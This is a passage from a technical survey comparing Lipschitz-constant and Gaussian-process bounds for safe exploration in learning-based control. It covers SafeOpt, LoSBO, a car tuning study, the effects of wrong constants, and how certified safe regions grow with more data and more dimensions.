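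### Replacing the smoothness constant with a distribution

Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, use neither B nor L. They treat f as a random function. The user specifies its distribution by choosing basis functions and a distribution for their coefficients. The algorithm draws many functions from this distribution, adjusts each to fit the readings to within simulated noise, and takes the highest and lowest values at each input as its bounds on f.

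The number of functions the method must draw depends on the number of inputs it must cover. On a grid of 1,000 inputs, the standard theorem requires 21,338 functions for the bounds to contain f with a probability of 90% and a confidence of 99.9%. Only 41 of these touched the bounds anywhere. A newer theorem takes advantage of this by counting such functions after the draw. With it, 674 functions were enough, and the bounds became narrower over most of the domain. Finding that number took 1,877 draws in all.

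The approach can handle functions that jump, which no finite L allows, if the chosen distribution includes jumps. But Tokmak and colleagues give up the worst-case guarantee for a fixed f. They also must assume that f, given the data, follows the same distribution as the adjusted functions, which generally isn't the one given by Bayes' rule. Spreading out the coefficients widens the bounds, much as a larger B would, so the user still has to judge how large and rough f may be.

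The guarantee covers each trial separately, and 20 independent trials at 90% each would all be safe only 12% of the time. A test on a Furuta pendulum nevertheless had no violations in 20 iterations. To draw the functions for this test, the team had to choose a length scale of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for the coefficients, and these choices may be no easier to justify than a norm bound.

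### How well anyone knows L

The same papers question whether L is any easier to find. The 2025 paper on norm estimation calls estimating L similarly nontrivial, and the 2026 paper says L is typically unknown as well. Both papers promote a competing approach, but a review by Stenger and colleagues also says that an upper bound on L is "not trivial" to determine. Menn and Trimpe, two of LoSBO's developers, co-wrote that review. The review suggests using a simulation or a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the result changes when an input changes.

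Lederer and colleagues note that simplified models of a control system often provide an upper limit on L. For a pendulum 1 metre long, gravity causes an angular acceleration of 9.8 times the sine of the angle. The slope of this acceleration with respect to the angle is at most 9.8, and an engineer who is slightly unsure of the length can use a slightly larger number.

This works best when f is the system's dynamics. When f is the safety value of a controller setting, it sums up a whole lap or episode, and no simple law limits how steeply it can change. The advantage of L is then mostly that an engineer can understand what a proposed value means and compare it with experience.

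Someone without a physical model could instead derive L from a GP prior, as Lederer and colleagues do for their own bound. In a 2019 simulation, they found that this value was 10 to 100 times too large. Such an excess is unsurprising given their formula. For one input, a squared exponential kernel with variance 1 and length scale ℓ, and a failure probability of 1%, the formula gives at least 32/ℓ, although the slope of a function drawn from the prior has a standard deviation of only 1/ℓ at any point. Most of the 32 comes from a worst-case constant in the proof.

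Such an excess hardly matters in their own GP bound, but with a Lipschitz envelope it might prevent exploration from starting. Taking L from the prior would also make the Lipschitz bounds depend on the kernel again.

### The car study in full

The car study of Menn and colleagues shows how engineers chose L for a real machine. For the simulations, they evaluated a grid of settings and combined the results with their knowledge of the system. Unsafe settings do no harm in a simulator, so this avoids the circularity. For the car itself, they relied on expert knowledge and what they had learned from the simulations. With every setting rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they used these values:

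| Experiment | L for sideways distance | L for rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 10 | 3 |
| Car, one setting free | 4 | 1.5 |
| Car, three settings free | 10 | 1.5 |

A smaller constant can be correct when only one setting varies, since f may be steeper in another direction. That could explain the 4, but not why the constant for rotation was half the simulated value even when all three settings varied. The paper doesn't explain this choice, which affects safety because using a smaller L certifies settings farther away as safe.

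In simulation, the team tuned one, two and three settings and compared several versions of their method with a version of SafeOpt for multiple safety functions. Each experiment had 100 runs, all starting from the same initial controller, and neither method had any violations. This doesn't show whether one method is safer than the other, because a method with violations in 1% of runs would have a 37% chance of completing 100 independent runs without one.

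The methods performed about equally well with one free setting. With two or three, the best results came from versions that chose the next settings during the current lap. The team needed this on the track because stopping the car after every lap was impractical. The safe set still depended only on completed laps.

Neither experiment on the track broke a safety limit. The first varied one setting over 15 trials and explored nearly the whole safe set. The value that gave the 70% gain lay close to the edge of that set. The second varied all three settings over 13 trials, starting from a reasonable safe setting found in the first, and gained about 28%.

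During the experiments, a fault in the communication protocol sent some false readings to the optimizer, and the team recovered the correct ones from the car's logs only afterwards. Menn and colleagues call this a realistic test and say the method proved robust, but their safety proof covers it only if the false readings were within E of the truth.

They also conclude that the tuning worked "without strong reliance on expert knowledge". This is hard to reconcile with their description of the setup, in which experts chose the range of every setting and helped choose L.

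A simulator can also help with the GP bound, because with only three settings it can provide the access that Wenzel and colleagues need to estimate a norm. But L is easier to carry over from the simulator to the car than the norm is. If the difference between the simulated and real safety functions has a slope of at most 1, adding 1 to the simulated L is enough. The norm of that difference could still be tiny, enormous or infinite, and the engineer would have no way to tell which.

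## What goes wrong when an assumption is false

An engineer who guesses B, or takes L from a simulator, may use a value that is too small. The harm depends on which constant is wrong, by how much, and whether the error shows up in the readings. Researchers have measured this harm more thoroughly for GP bounds than for Lipschitz bounds.

### Gaussian-process bounds with wrong constants

In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues tested the common habit of fixing the multiplier β at 2. They generated 100 random functions of one input between −2 and 2, each with a norm of 10 for a squared exponential kernel. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings and fitted a GP with the correct kernel. On average, the band of two standard deviations failed to contain the whole function in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets.

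The functions differed widely around that average, with a standard deviation of 3,882. This is close to the maximum possible for counts between 0 and 10,000 with this average (about 4,450), so for many functions the band must have failed either almost always or almost never. This is probably because all the readings came from inputs between 0 and 1, but the team checked the band over the whole range. Far from the data the band is ±2, so any function that exceeds 2 there falls outside it with nearly every data set.

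Such a failure would not make the original SafeOpt unsafe, because it uses the GP interval only at inputs it has already certified. The team's main experiment is therefore better evidence about safety, because it counts unsafe trials. They ran SafeOpt and LoSBO on 100 functions of norm 10, with 10,000 runs per function and 20 trials per run. They set the threshold h slightly below each function's average value, so that part of the range was unsafe. SafeOpt used either β = 2 or the computable multiplier with δ = 0.01 and different values of B.

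| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.018% | 90.90% |

Final performance is the height above h of the input the learner considers best, as a share of the greatest height possible.

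With B = 2.5, 0.859% of runs were unsafe on average, which is within the 1% that δ allows. This average is misleading, because a valid bound keeps the rate below 1% for every function, and on the worst one it was 13%. The paper's introductory example uses a single function whose counts of unsafe runs (2,862 with β = 2 and 1,338 with B = 2.5) are identical to those of the worst function in the table, so the example is an extreme case among the 100.

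With the correct B, none of SafeOpt's million runs was unsafe, although δ allowed 10,000. But nearly a third of the runs never moved beyond the starting input, largely because the confidence interval there was too wide. With the paper's settings for this comparison and a kernel variance of 1, 20 readings at one input leave an interval of about ±0.04 for β = 2, ±0.07 for B = 2.5, ±0.23 for B = 10 and ±0.46 for B = 20. SafeOpt cannot certify a neighbouring input until the estimated value at the start exceeds h by more than this half-width. In place of the half-width, LoSBO subtracts only E, which was 0.02.

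B = 2.5 was safer than β = 2 because the noise was so small that, by the same calculation, B = 2.5 gave a β of roughly 3.

A wrong length scale did more harm. In another test, the team generated functions with a Matérn kernel and gave the GP a length scale four times too long, while leaving B at 10. 12.57% of runs were unsafe. The paper also reports that the worst function had 943 unsafe runs out of 10,000, or 9.43%. The worst rate cannot be lower than the average, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

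The stretched length scale also makes the norm bound B wrong. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2, making the length scale four times longer can make the norm of a rapidly varying function up to eight times larger. A function with a norm of 10 under the correct kernel could therefore need a B of nearly 80 under the stretched one.

The opposite error, a length scale five times too short, slowed both algorithms more, and the paper mentions no violations for it. Using a squared exponential kernel for functions from a Matérn kernel made almost no difference to performance, even though such functions generally don't meet the assumption of a finite norm in the squared exponential kernel's space.

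Such problems have also occurred outside synthetic tests. Stenger and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Wischnewski and colleagues that reported safety violations caused by wrong GP settings. Many later studies of safe tuning have kept these settings fixed during a run, but Stenger and colleagues note that it is not always clear how to choose them for a truly unknown function.

### What the comparison left out

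LoSBO had no safety violations in tests where its assumptions were true. Fiedler and colleagues calculated each function's steepest slope on a fine grid, added 10%, and used the result as the Lipschitz bound L. They set the noise bound E to twice the largest error the simulated noise could produce. The safety proof already rules out violations under these conditions, so the zeros in the table confirm that the program works but do not test LoSBO's assumptions.

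The starting inputs also favoured LoSBO a little. They came from a region where f was at least h + E, which is almost exactly what LoSBO needs to take its first step. SafeOpt with the correct B needed a much larger margin.

The paper therefore tested the GP with a B four times too small and a length scale four times too long, but never tested LoSBO with an L four times too small. Its later experiments, on the version of LoSBO that needs no grid, again took L from the true function. A 2025 summary by Fiedler and colleagues reuses the same results.

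The team gave SafeOpt the same L as LoSBO, so a wrong value would have endangered both.

### A slope steeper than L

If the assumed Lipschitz constant L is too small, the learner can certify unsafe inputs. Suppose it assumes L = 2, but f falls at a slope of 3 in one direction. If the learner measures a value of 1 without noise and the safety threshold is h = 0, it certifies every input within a distance of 1/2. But f reaches zero at a distance of 1/3 and falls to −0.5 at the edge of the certified region, so the outer third of the region is unsafe in that direction. If L were only a quarter of the true slope, three quarters of the region would be unsafe in that direction.

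The size of the violation depends on the value the learner steps from. With these slopes, a full step from a value of 1 ends 0.5 below the threshold, while a full step from 0.1 ends only 0.05 below it. A learner that approaches the edge gradually would therefore cross it only slightly. LoSBO tends to choose inputs where its GP is most uncertain, which are often far from earlier trials, so it may well take the larger step.

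By comparing the two readings after a cautious first trial, the learner could have found that L = 2 is too small before running any unsafe trial. At a distance of 0.2, f has dropped by 0.6 to 0.4, but L = 2 allows a drop of at most 0.4. If each reading may be wrong by up to 0.1, however, L = 2 allows the readings to differ by up to 0.6, so they no longer show that L is too small.

The function can also start to fall too late for earlier trials to reveal that L is too small. Suppose f stays at 1 up to a distance of 0.25 and then falls at a slope of 3. A trial at 0.25 returns 1, which is consistent with any L, and extends the certified region to 0.75, where f is −0.5.

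An L that is too small does not always cause a violation. The certificate for an input stays valid as long as the average slope between that input and the measured one is at most L. If f falls at a slope of 3 over a distance of 0.1 and then levels off at 0.7, the learner in the example does not violate the constraint.

### One reading with an error larger than E

Now suppose that L = 2 is correct and E = 0.1, but one reading has an error of 0.5, so the learner reads 0.7 when the true value is 0.2. It certifies every input within (0.7 − 0.1)/2 = 0.3 of the measured one. If f falls at the full slope of 2, it reaches zero at a distance of 0.1 and −0.4 at a distance of 0.3.

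If L is correct, the violation is at most 0.4 here, the amount by which the error exceeds E. If L is wrong, the violation has no such limit, because the effect of the wrong L grows with the distance the learner covers.

Repeating the trial would expose the bad reading. If the second error is within E, the second reading is at most 0.3, so the two differ by at least 0.4. They could differ by at most 0.2 if both errors were within E. But LoSBO does not compare its readings with one another, and it may never return to that input. A constant offset, such as a sensor that always reads 0.5 too high, is worse because repeated readings agree and the error cannot be detected from the data.

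A GP handles a single bad reading better than a Lipschitz bound does, at least in principle. After ten readings at the same input, an error of 0.5 in one of them shifts the mean by about 0.05. This helps a learner that recalculates its safe set from the latest interval. But the original SafeOpt keeps the tightest bounds it has computed, so an early mistake can persist there too.

### Experiments with a wrong L

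*Lipschitz Constants in Experimental Optimization* (Bunin and François, 2016) discusses ways to check an estimate of the Lipschitz constant L against data. It uses Lipschitz bounds to keep industrial processes within their limits while an algorithm improves the operating conditions. The method starts with an estimate of L from a model or early data, compares every pair of readings, and raises the estimate whenever a pair contradicts it.

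In simulations from before 2017 on six problems with safety limits, some of the estimates were too small and let the algorithm break a limit. The violations were rare and tiny on some problems and larger and more frequent on others, though Bunin and François rarely saw violations that were consistently large. They think the comparison of readings eventually corrected poor first estimates. In a 2014 experiment on a real fuel-cell stack, the method kept within both limits and came close to the best efficiency. Bunin and François describe these results only in words, so there is no violation rate to compare with those for the GP.

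Such tests are hard to interpret on a real system because nobody knows the true Lipschitz constant L. A violation is the strongest evidence that an estimate of L was too small, while very slow progress may mean it was too large.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave their method a wrong L in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*. The method checks a planned sequence of commands before a robot carries it out. It bounds the error of an approximate model of the robot with a Lipschitz envelope, then certifies the plan only if every predicted position avoids the obstacles. With a valid L, every complete prediction in their main experiments contained the robot's true path.

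In the test with a wrong Lipschitz constant L, the model error was flat at every measured point but rose steeply beyond a certain speed. The true slope was about 32 times the assumed L, but the readings came only from the flat region, so no pair of them contradicted it. The method certified a plan that led the simulated robot into the obstacle.

When the team added bounded measurement noise, the same L passed the check again, but the allowance for noise widened the predicted region so much that the method did not certify the plan. This prevented the accident by chance, without helping to reveal the mistake. Even after the team halved L again, the check rejected it in only 9 of 140 conditions.

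Estimating L from the same data would have failed too. Three established slope estimators all returned zero because the data contained no slope. One of them, LACKI, takes the steepest slope between readings after allowing for noise. Huang, Roberts and Calliess note that its estimates from finite data never exceed the true L. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) includes a test function designed to defeat Strongin's method, another of the three.

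Newer proposals still depend on the slopes in the data. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* suggests fitting a distribution to the steepest slopes in many random samples of past data and using the distribution's upper limit as L. This can give an L above the steepest observed slope, but if the system was flat everywhere it was measured, the data contain no information about how steep it is elsewhere.

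Noise can instead make the estimated slope too large. Two readings 0.001 apart with errors of 0.05 in opposite directions give an apparent slope of 100 even if f is flat. Calliess describes the usual remedy of subtracting twice the noise bound from each difference between readings, but points out that it is often unclear where that bound should come from.

More data can make an unsafe method's predictions narrower and less reliable. In a car simulation, Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested a rival method that fits one error limit to all its readings and applies it everywhere. For plans that entered unmeasured regions, its predictions contained 42% of the true paths with 25 readings and under 5% with 400. The extra readings all came from conditions already measured, so they narrowed the error limit without adding information about the unmeasured regions.

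### Tyres, contact and other sudden changes

The car in that simulation shows how a physical system can change without warning. The error in its approximate model is zero until the sideways acceleration in a bend exceeds 0.9 times gravity, the limit of the tyres' grip. At a steering angle of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), the car reaches this limit at roughly 53 km/h. Data from slower driving at that angle match the model exactly.

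A Lipschitz bound can account for this change, because the error grows smoothly past the limit with a finite slope. Huang, Zhang and colleagues calculated a valid bound from the formula for the error, which an engineer with a real car would not have. With a squared exponential kernel, no norm bound B is large enough, because a function in that kernel's space that is zero over a range of speeds must be zero at all speeds. A rougher Matérn kernel allows a function that is zero over only some speeds, but the function's norm would again be hard to know.

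A jump in the safety function violates the assumptions behind both Lipschitz and Gaussian-process bounds. Suppose the function is 1 until a robot's hand touches a table at x = 0.2, and −1 from there on. No finite L is valid. With L = 2, the learner takes one reading at x = 0 and certifies everything up to 0.5, including inputs beyond the jump. Raising L to 10 only delays the accident. The learner certifies inputs up to 0.1, then up to 0.2, and after a reading any closer to the table it certifies inputs beyond 0.2. All the readings so far are 1, so the learner can't detect the jump from them. For the usual kernels, every function in the RKHS is continuous, so a jump also violates the norm assumption for every B.

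Engineers can sometimes avoid a jump by choosing another safety function. For example, they can use the distance between the hand and the table, which shrinks continuously, instead of the force on the hand, which jumps at contact. Avoiding a jump is harder when failure ends the experiment. Stenger and colleagues describe tuning problems in which an unstable robot has to be stopped early, so the trial returns no score. Engineers often record a fixed penalty instead, but the score then tends to jump at the boundary between success and failure, which violates the GP's smoothness assumption. Designing a penalty that avoids this can take considerable expertise.

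### Which errors leave a trace in the data

| False assumption | What can reveal it | When the data are silent |
|---|---|---|
| L too small | Two readings differ by more than L times their distance, plus 2E | The steep part lies between or beyond the measured inputs, or noise could explain the difference |
| E too small | Two readings at the same input differ by more than 2E | The learner does not repeat the trial, or every reading has the same offset |
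| f jumps | A trial on the far side | Until that trial |
| B too small | Every function that fits the readings has a norm above B | The learner has not measured the rough part |
| Length scale too long | Too many new readings fall outside the predicted range | There are few readings, or f varies slowly where the learner has measured it |
| Noise scale R too small | Repeated readings scatter too widely | Large errors are rare, or every reading has the same offset |

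Some of these checks have little statistical power in a short run. Even with a correct model, about one reading in 20 falls outside a 95% range, so one or two such readings in 20 trials don't show whether the length scale is wrong.

A contradiction also doesn't show which assumption is wrong. In the example with a slope of 3, the readings of 1 and 0.4 contradict L = 2 if there is no noise. An engineer could remove the contradiction by raising L to 3 or by raising E to 0.1. If L is wrong, raising E leaves the slope underestimated. A GP has more possible sources of error, because a wrong kernel, length scale, B or noise model can produce a similar contradiction.

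These checks can prevent an accident only if the contradiction appears in a safe trial and the learner then acts on it. LoSBO never removes an input from its safe set, so correcting L during a run protects only against new mistakes. To remove inputs that were wrongly certified earlier, the engineer has to recalculate the certified region around every earlier trial with the larger L.

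## How quickly the certified safe region grows

Even if all its constants are correct, a learner can expand the safe region too slowly to be useful. Every trial uses up something, such as a lap of the track, so it matters how much each reading adds to the certified region.

### Three readings of a flat function

The figures in this example are calculated from the formulas, not measured in an experiment. Suppose f has one input, the readings are noise-free, and h = 0. The kernel is squared exponential with variance 1 and length scale ℓ = 1, and the norm bound is B = 2. B/ℓ bounds the slope of every function with norm at most B, so L = 2 is a valid Lipschitz constant for the same functions. The kernel interval is the deterministic, noise-free interval from Maddalena and colleagues.

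The learner measures f(0) = 1. The Lipschitz bound certifies inputs up to 0.50 and the kernel bound certifies inputs up to 0.54. For any first reading y between 0 and B, these distances are y/L and

ℓ · √(−ln(1 − y²/B²)).

The second distance is always at least as large as the first, and the two are nearly equal for low readings. The second distance is also proportional to the length scale ℓ, so doubling ℓ doubles the distance. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* uses this link. Its method extends the safe set with GP intervals alone, and a suitable length scale makes the set grow much as it would under a Lipschitz rule.

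Next, the learner measures 1 again at 0.4, and then at 0.8. The table shows the farthest certified input after each reading.

| Readings so far, all equal to 1 | Lipschitz, L = 2 | Kernel, B = 2 | Lipschitz, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| at 0 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| at 0 and 0.4 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.40 |
| at 0, 0.4 and 0.8 | 1.30 | 1.77 | 1.80 |

The Lipschitz bound with L = 2 always reaches 0.50 past the newest reading, because earlier readings add nothing there. The kernel bound reaches 0.54, then 0.68, then 0.97 past it, because a function of norm at most 2 that has taken the same value three times in a row cannot drop steeply right afterward.

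The last column shows that the kernel bound doesn't always certify a larger region than the Lipschitz bound. An engineer may know from physics that f is less steep than the norm bound allows. With L = 1, the Lipschitz bound certifies a much larger region at first and still a slightly larger one after three readings. Overstating B also weakens the kernel bound. With B = 4, it reaches only 0.83 after two readings, less than the 0.90 that L = 2 gives.

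The kernel bound certifies inputs farther past each successive reading because the squared exponential kernel is smooth. With the roughest Matérn kernel (ν = 1/2) and the same B and ℓ, a first reading of 1 certifies inputs up to 0.144. A second reading of 1, taken at 0.14, certifies inputs only 0.147 past that point.

### What the extra reach costs

Suppose f stays at 1 until just after 0.4 and then falls with slope 2. This function agrees with the first two readings and satisfies the Lipschitz bound L = 2. It crosses zero just after 0.90 and reaches about −0.36 at 1.08. A learner using the Lipschitz bound stops at 0.90, while one using the kernel bound certifies everything up to 1.08, including the unsafe stretch that starts just after 0.90.

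The kernel theorem still holds, because this f has a kink and so lies outside the kernel's space. But the bound can also fail for a smooth function. One with a norm of 2.23 passes through both readings and equals −0.1 at 1.08, so underestimating the norm by about 10% is enough to certify an unsafe input.

### Repeated readings at one input

With noisy readings, the learner may have to repeat a trial before it can expand the certified safe region. After n readings at one input, a GP with kernel variance 1 has a posterior standard deviation of √(λ/(n + λ)) at that input. The multiplier β grows very slowly, so the confidence interval narrows roughly as 1/√n.

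The Lipschitz interval runs from the highest reading minus E to the lowest reading plus E. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −E and E, the gap between the highest and lowest readings averages 2E(n − 1)/(n + 1). The interval's average width is therefore

2E − 2E(n − 1)/(n + 1) = 4E/(n + 1).

Ten times as many readings make the GP interval about three times narrower and the Lipschitz interval about ten times narrower.

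The table gives the average distance that the original SafeOpt and the Lipschitz envelope certify around a safe input where f = 0.5, with h = 0, L = 2 and errors spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. The GP has the constants of the earlier worked example (B = 10, λ = 0.01, R = 0.1, δ = 0.01). If f were known exactly at that input, the distance would be 0.25.

| Readings | SafeOpt | Envelope, E = 0.1 | Envelope, E = 0.12 |
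|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The envelope certifies most of the distance it can from a single reading, while SafeOpt needs several readings before it can certify anything new. The same need kept many SafeOpt runs with a correct B from ever starting to explore. With E overstated at 0.12, the distance levels off at 0.24 however often the learner repeats the trial.

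Huang and colleagues describe how often errors come close to their limits with a number η, defined so that the chance of an error lying within a small distance s of its limit is at least proportional to s^η. Evenly spread errors have η = 1. After n measurements at a single input, the interval shrinks roughly as n^(−1/η). If each error is the sum of two independent, evenly spread errors, η is 2 and the interval narrows no faster than it would with averaging. With three such parts, η is 3 and averaging is faster.

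### Convergence over a whole region

Huang and colleagues extend this comparison from one input to a region with d input dimensions. They assume independent, bounded errors, an L at least as large as the true one, and inputs drawn at random so that no part of the region is neglected. The largest error of the midpoint estimate anywhere in the region then shrinks at least as fast as

(ln n / n)^(1/(d + η)).

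If E is exactly right, the upper and lower surfaces of the envelope converge to f at the same rate. When the noise is normal, GP regression attains the best possible exponent for Lipschitz functions, 1/(d + 2). The envelope should therefore converge faster than GP regression in the long run if η is below 2, and more slowly if η is above 2. Nobody has proved that the envelope's rate is the best possible under bounded noise, although it matches known optimal rates in related problems.

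Ignoring the logarithmic factor, halving the envelope's error takes 2^(d+η) times as many readings. With evenly spread errors (η = 1), that is 4 times as many for one input dimension and 128 times as many for six. An exponent of d + 2 gives 8 and 256. The envelope's factor is half as large in each case, but both factors are discouragingly large in six dimensions.

A safe learner cannot draw inputs at random from the whole region, because some may be unsafe, so the theorem at best describes how the envelope tightens inside a part already certified. A second result allows the system's own motion to generate the inputs, as when a robot learns its dynamics while moving. The average error of the estimate at the next state then tends to zero, even if the system never visits much of its state space. This helps a controller that stays in familiar regions, but it doesn't certify new ones.

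How kernel bounds with a norm limit tighten with more data depends on whether they average out the noise. In 2025, Lahr and colleagues compared their deterministic bound with a probabilistic GP bound on random functions of norm 1, with measurement errors of at most 0.01. The deterministic intervals were much narrower with few readings, but after a while they almost stopped improving, whereas the probabilistic ones kept shrinking up to 1,000 readings.

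The location of the readings also matters. In a 2020 test, Maddalena and colleagues bounded a function of two inputs from 625 noisy readings. The average error bound was 2.10 when the readings formed a regular grid and 3.60 when they were scattered at random, with the worst peaks at the border. Adding 44 readings along the border to the scattered set reduced the average to 2.66. In a one-dimensional test, going from 20 to 100 readings narrowed the bounds on average but widened them at the ends.

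A bound that widens after a new reading is awkward for safe exploration, where the goal is to expand from the edge of the data. A learner can avoid the widening by keeping the old bound wherever it was tighter. Later exact kernel bounds don't have this problem, because an additional reading can only rule functions out.

### More settings, many more trials

Suppose each reading certifies a box that extends 0.1 in every direction. This would happen if f were 0.4 above the threshold, L were 4 and distance meant the largest change in any one setting. Each box has sides of 0.2, so covering a unit cube with d settings takes at least 5^d readings, which is 25 for two settings and 15,625 for six. With straight-line distance, the certified regions are balls. A six-dimensional ball fills about 8% of the box around it, so six settings would take more than 190,000 readings.

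Even these numbers are minimums, because they apply to a learner that can place its trials anywhere. A safe learner must place each trial inside the region it has already certified. With one setting, the edge of that region moves only 0.1 per trial, and covering the interval takes nine trials instead of five.

In the car study's experiment with three free settings, the safety value for rotation could never exceed 0.2 and its Lipschitz constant was 1.5, so one lap could certify only settings within 0.13 of those it tested. Apart from the initial safe set, the 13 laps could have certified at most about a quarter of the cube of possible settings, even if none of the certified regions had overlapped, but they still improved the tracking score.

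### Information gain for smooth and rough kernels

A GP might seem to escape this problem because a smooth kernel lets each measurement inform a larger area. Srinivas and colleagues argued in 2009 that the smoothness of the squared exponential kernel effectively counteracts the growth in difficulty with dimension. They based this argument on the maximum information gain γ_t, which affects both the width of the confidence interval and the number of trials in the exploration theorems.

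Researchers have since worked out how fast γ_t grows. The lower Matérn exponent, d/(2ν + d), comes from *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020), whose proof assumed a property of the kernel that nobody had verified in general. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) removed that assumption at the price of a larger logarithmic factor. Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, then proved upper and lower bounds that agree up to a constant:

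| Kernel | Growth of γ_t | d = 2 | d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | t^(d/(2ν+d)) | t^0.29 | t^0.55 |
| Squared exponential | (ln t)^(d+1) / (ln ln t)^d | (ln t)³ / (ln ln t)² | (ln t)⁷ / (ln ln t)⁶ |

A higher dimension raises the power of t for a rough kernel, but only the power of a logarithm for the squared exponential kernel. The squared exponential rate is therefore far better for very large t, though it may not be for realistic t. With all constants set to one and d = 6, the squared exponential formula gives about 14,000 at t = 1,000, compared with 43 for the Matérn formula, and it becomes the smaller only beyond 10¹³ readings. The true constants could change these numbers a lot, so the rates are a poor guide to a run of 20 or even 1,000 trials.

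The growth rate of the information gain γ_t also determines whether the exploration guarantees give a finite t. Fiedler and colleagues point out that SafeOpt's guarantee depends on the kernel in this way. The SafeMDP theorem requires t to outgrow β_t²γ_t, and β_t² grows at least as fast as γ_t, so γ_t must grow more slowly than the square root of t. For a Matérn kernel on a continuous region, this requires d < 2ν. With ν = 5/2, the guarantee covers up to four dimensions, whereas the original information-gain bound supported only one. On a finite grid, the required t is always finite because repeated readings at the same points add little information, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with d.

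The lower bounds show that no algorithm can avoid this difficulty. Earlier proofs of such bounds use a function that is flat except for one narrow bump of height 2ε. The norm bound B limits how narrow the bump can be, but for the squared exponential kernel its width can still shrink in proportion to 1/√ln(B/ε). The unit cube then has room for about (ln(B/ε))^(d/2) non-overlapping bump positions. A learner that doesn't know which position holds the bump has to check them all, and each check takes on the order of 1/ε² noisy measurements.

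Iwazaki (2026), in *Tighter Regret Lower Bound for Gaussian Process Bandits with Squared Exponential Kernel*, used a harder family of functions on the surface of a sphere to raise the exponent from d/2 to d. Finding an input within ε of the best one takes at least on the order of

(1/ε²) · (ln(1/ε))^d / (ln ln(1/ε))^d

trials. This nearly matches the best known algorithms. The theorem is about finding a maximum, with no safety constraint. Turned upside down, however, the bumps become dips that could take a function from just above h to below it, so certifying a region with little margin should be similarly hard.

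The following table roughly estimates how many times more readings a learner needs to reduce its error from 0.1 to 0.01, ignoring some logarithmic factors.

| Assumption about f | d = 2 | d = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, with evenly spread errors | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Norm bound, Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 | 630 | 25,000 |
| Norm bound, squared exponential kernel | 400 | 6,400 |

The Lipschitz row uses Huang and colleagues' convergence rate for the largest error anywhere. The other rows use the best known rates for finding a maximum. All three rows assume the learner can sample everywhere, so they understate what a safe learner needs.

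The GP rows are lower because their kernels encode stronger assumptions about f. Functions in the RKHS of a Matérn kernel have roughly ν + d/2 derivatives, so ν = 5/2 gives 3.5 derivatives in two dimensions and 5.5 in six. An engineer who keeps the same kernel while adding settings is therefore assuming a smoother f each time, which accounts for part of the apparent saving.

### A direct comparison on a dynamical system

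*Scalable synthesis of safety certificates from data with application to learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2017) uses both kinds of bounds in one control method. The method splits a system's motion into a known linear part and an unknown part that depends on the state, and measures the unknown part without noise. It then looks for an ellipse of states and a simple controller that keeps the system from moving outwards at the ellipse's edge. Another controller, possibly an unsafe learning one, can act freely inside the ellipse, and the simple controller takes over at the edge.

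The Lipschitz version adds an allowance of δ times a Lipschitz constant to each measured effect, which covers all states within a distance δ of the measured state. Every state in the ellipse must lie within δ of a measured state, so the safe set can't extend more than δ beyond the data. Wabersich and Zeilinger conclude that this version allows almost no exploration beyond the data.

The approach also needs a lot of data. In a simulated convoy of five vehicles, two cars had unknown behaviour that depended on distance and speed. The data covered values from −0.8 to 0.8 with δ = 0.013. If distance and speed both span that range, covering them takes at least 4,800 readings for each of the two cars.

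The GP version replaces the fixed allowance with the GP confidence interval, so the ellipse can include states far from any measurement. In a simulation with two state variables, the initial data covered only values between −0.2 and 0.2. The learner collected more data as the system moved and recalculated the safe set every 0.2 seconds. The set stopped changing after 2.5 seconds, and the safe controller intervened three times.

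This is a real advantage, but part of it comes from how the method uses the Lipschitz constant. The limit of δ is specific to this design. A full Lipschitz envelope widens gradually with distance from the data, so it can certify states more than δ away wherever the measured behaviour leaves enough margin, as the flat function showed.

The GP version also has a weaker guarantee. Its band extends three standard deviations either side of the mean, so it holds with 99.73% probability at any one state chosen beforehand. But certifying the ellipse requires the band to hold at every state along its edge. By the earlier calculation, covering a thousand states at once takes a multiplier of about 5 rather than 3. Wabersich and Zeilinger mention a uniform multiplier only as an alternative and didn't use it in their simulation.

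The kernel settings in that simulation may also have made the confidence band too narrow. The prior standard deviation was 0.05, so the band extends only 0.15 on each side of the prior mean far from the data. The second component of the true unknown part was −0.8x₂³, whose size exceeds 0.15 once x₂ is more than about 0.57 from zero. If the prior mean was zero, the band was wrong at unvisited states beyond that distance. This term pushes x₂ back towards zero, so the error may have done no harm here. If the term had the opposite sign, the method could have used the same band to certify states from which the system escapes.

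Even when a GP lets the safe set grow, the set can grow much less than the confidence intervals narrow. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) reports a two-dimensional simulation in which the average interval width fell by about 70% over twelve rounds of exploration. The certified region's area grew by 27.7%, though it sometimes shrank slightly along the way. If the region kept its shape, its edge moved outwards by only about 13%.

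## Predicting several steps ahead in unknown dynamics

When f describes a system's dynamics, prediction errors build up from step to step, so a tight one-step bound doesn't by itself make a trial safe. For example, a controller may have to predict twenty steps ahead to fly a drone past a wall.

### How a small error grows

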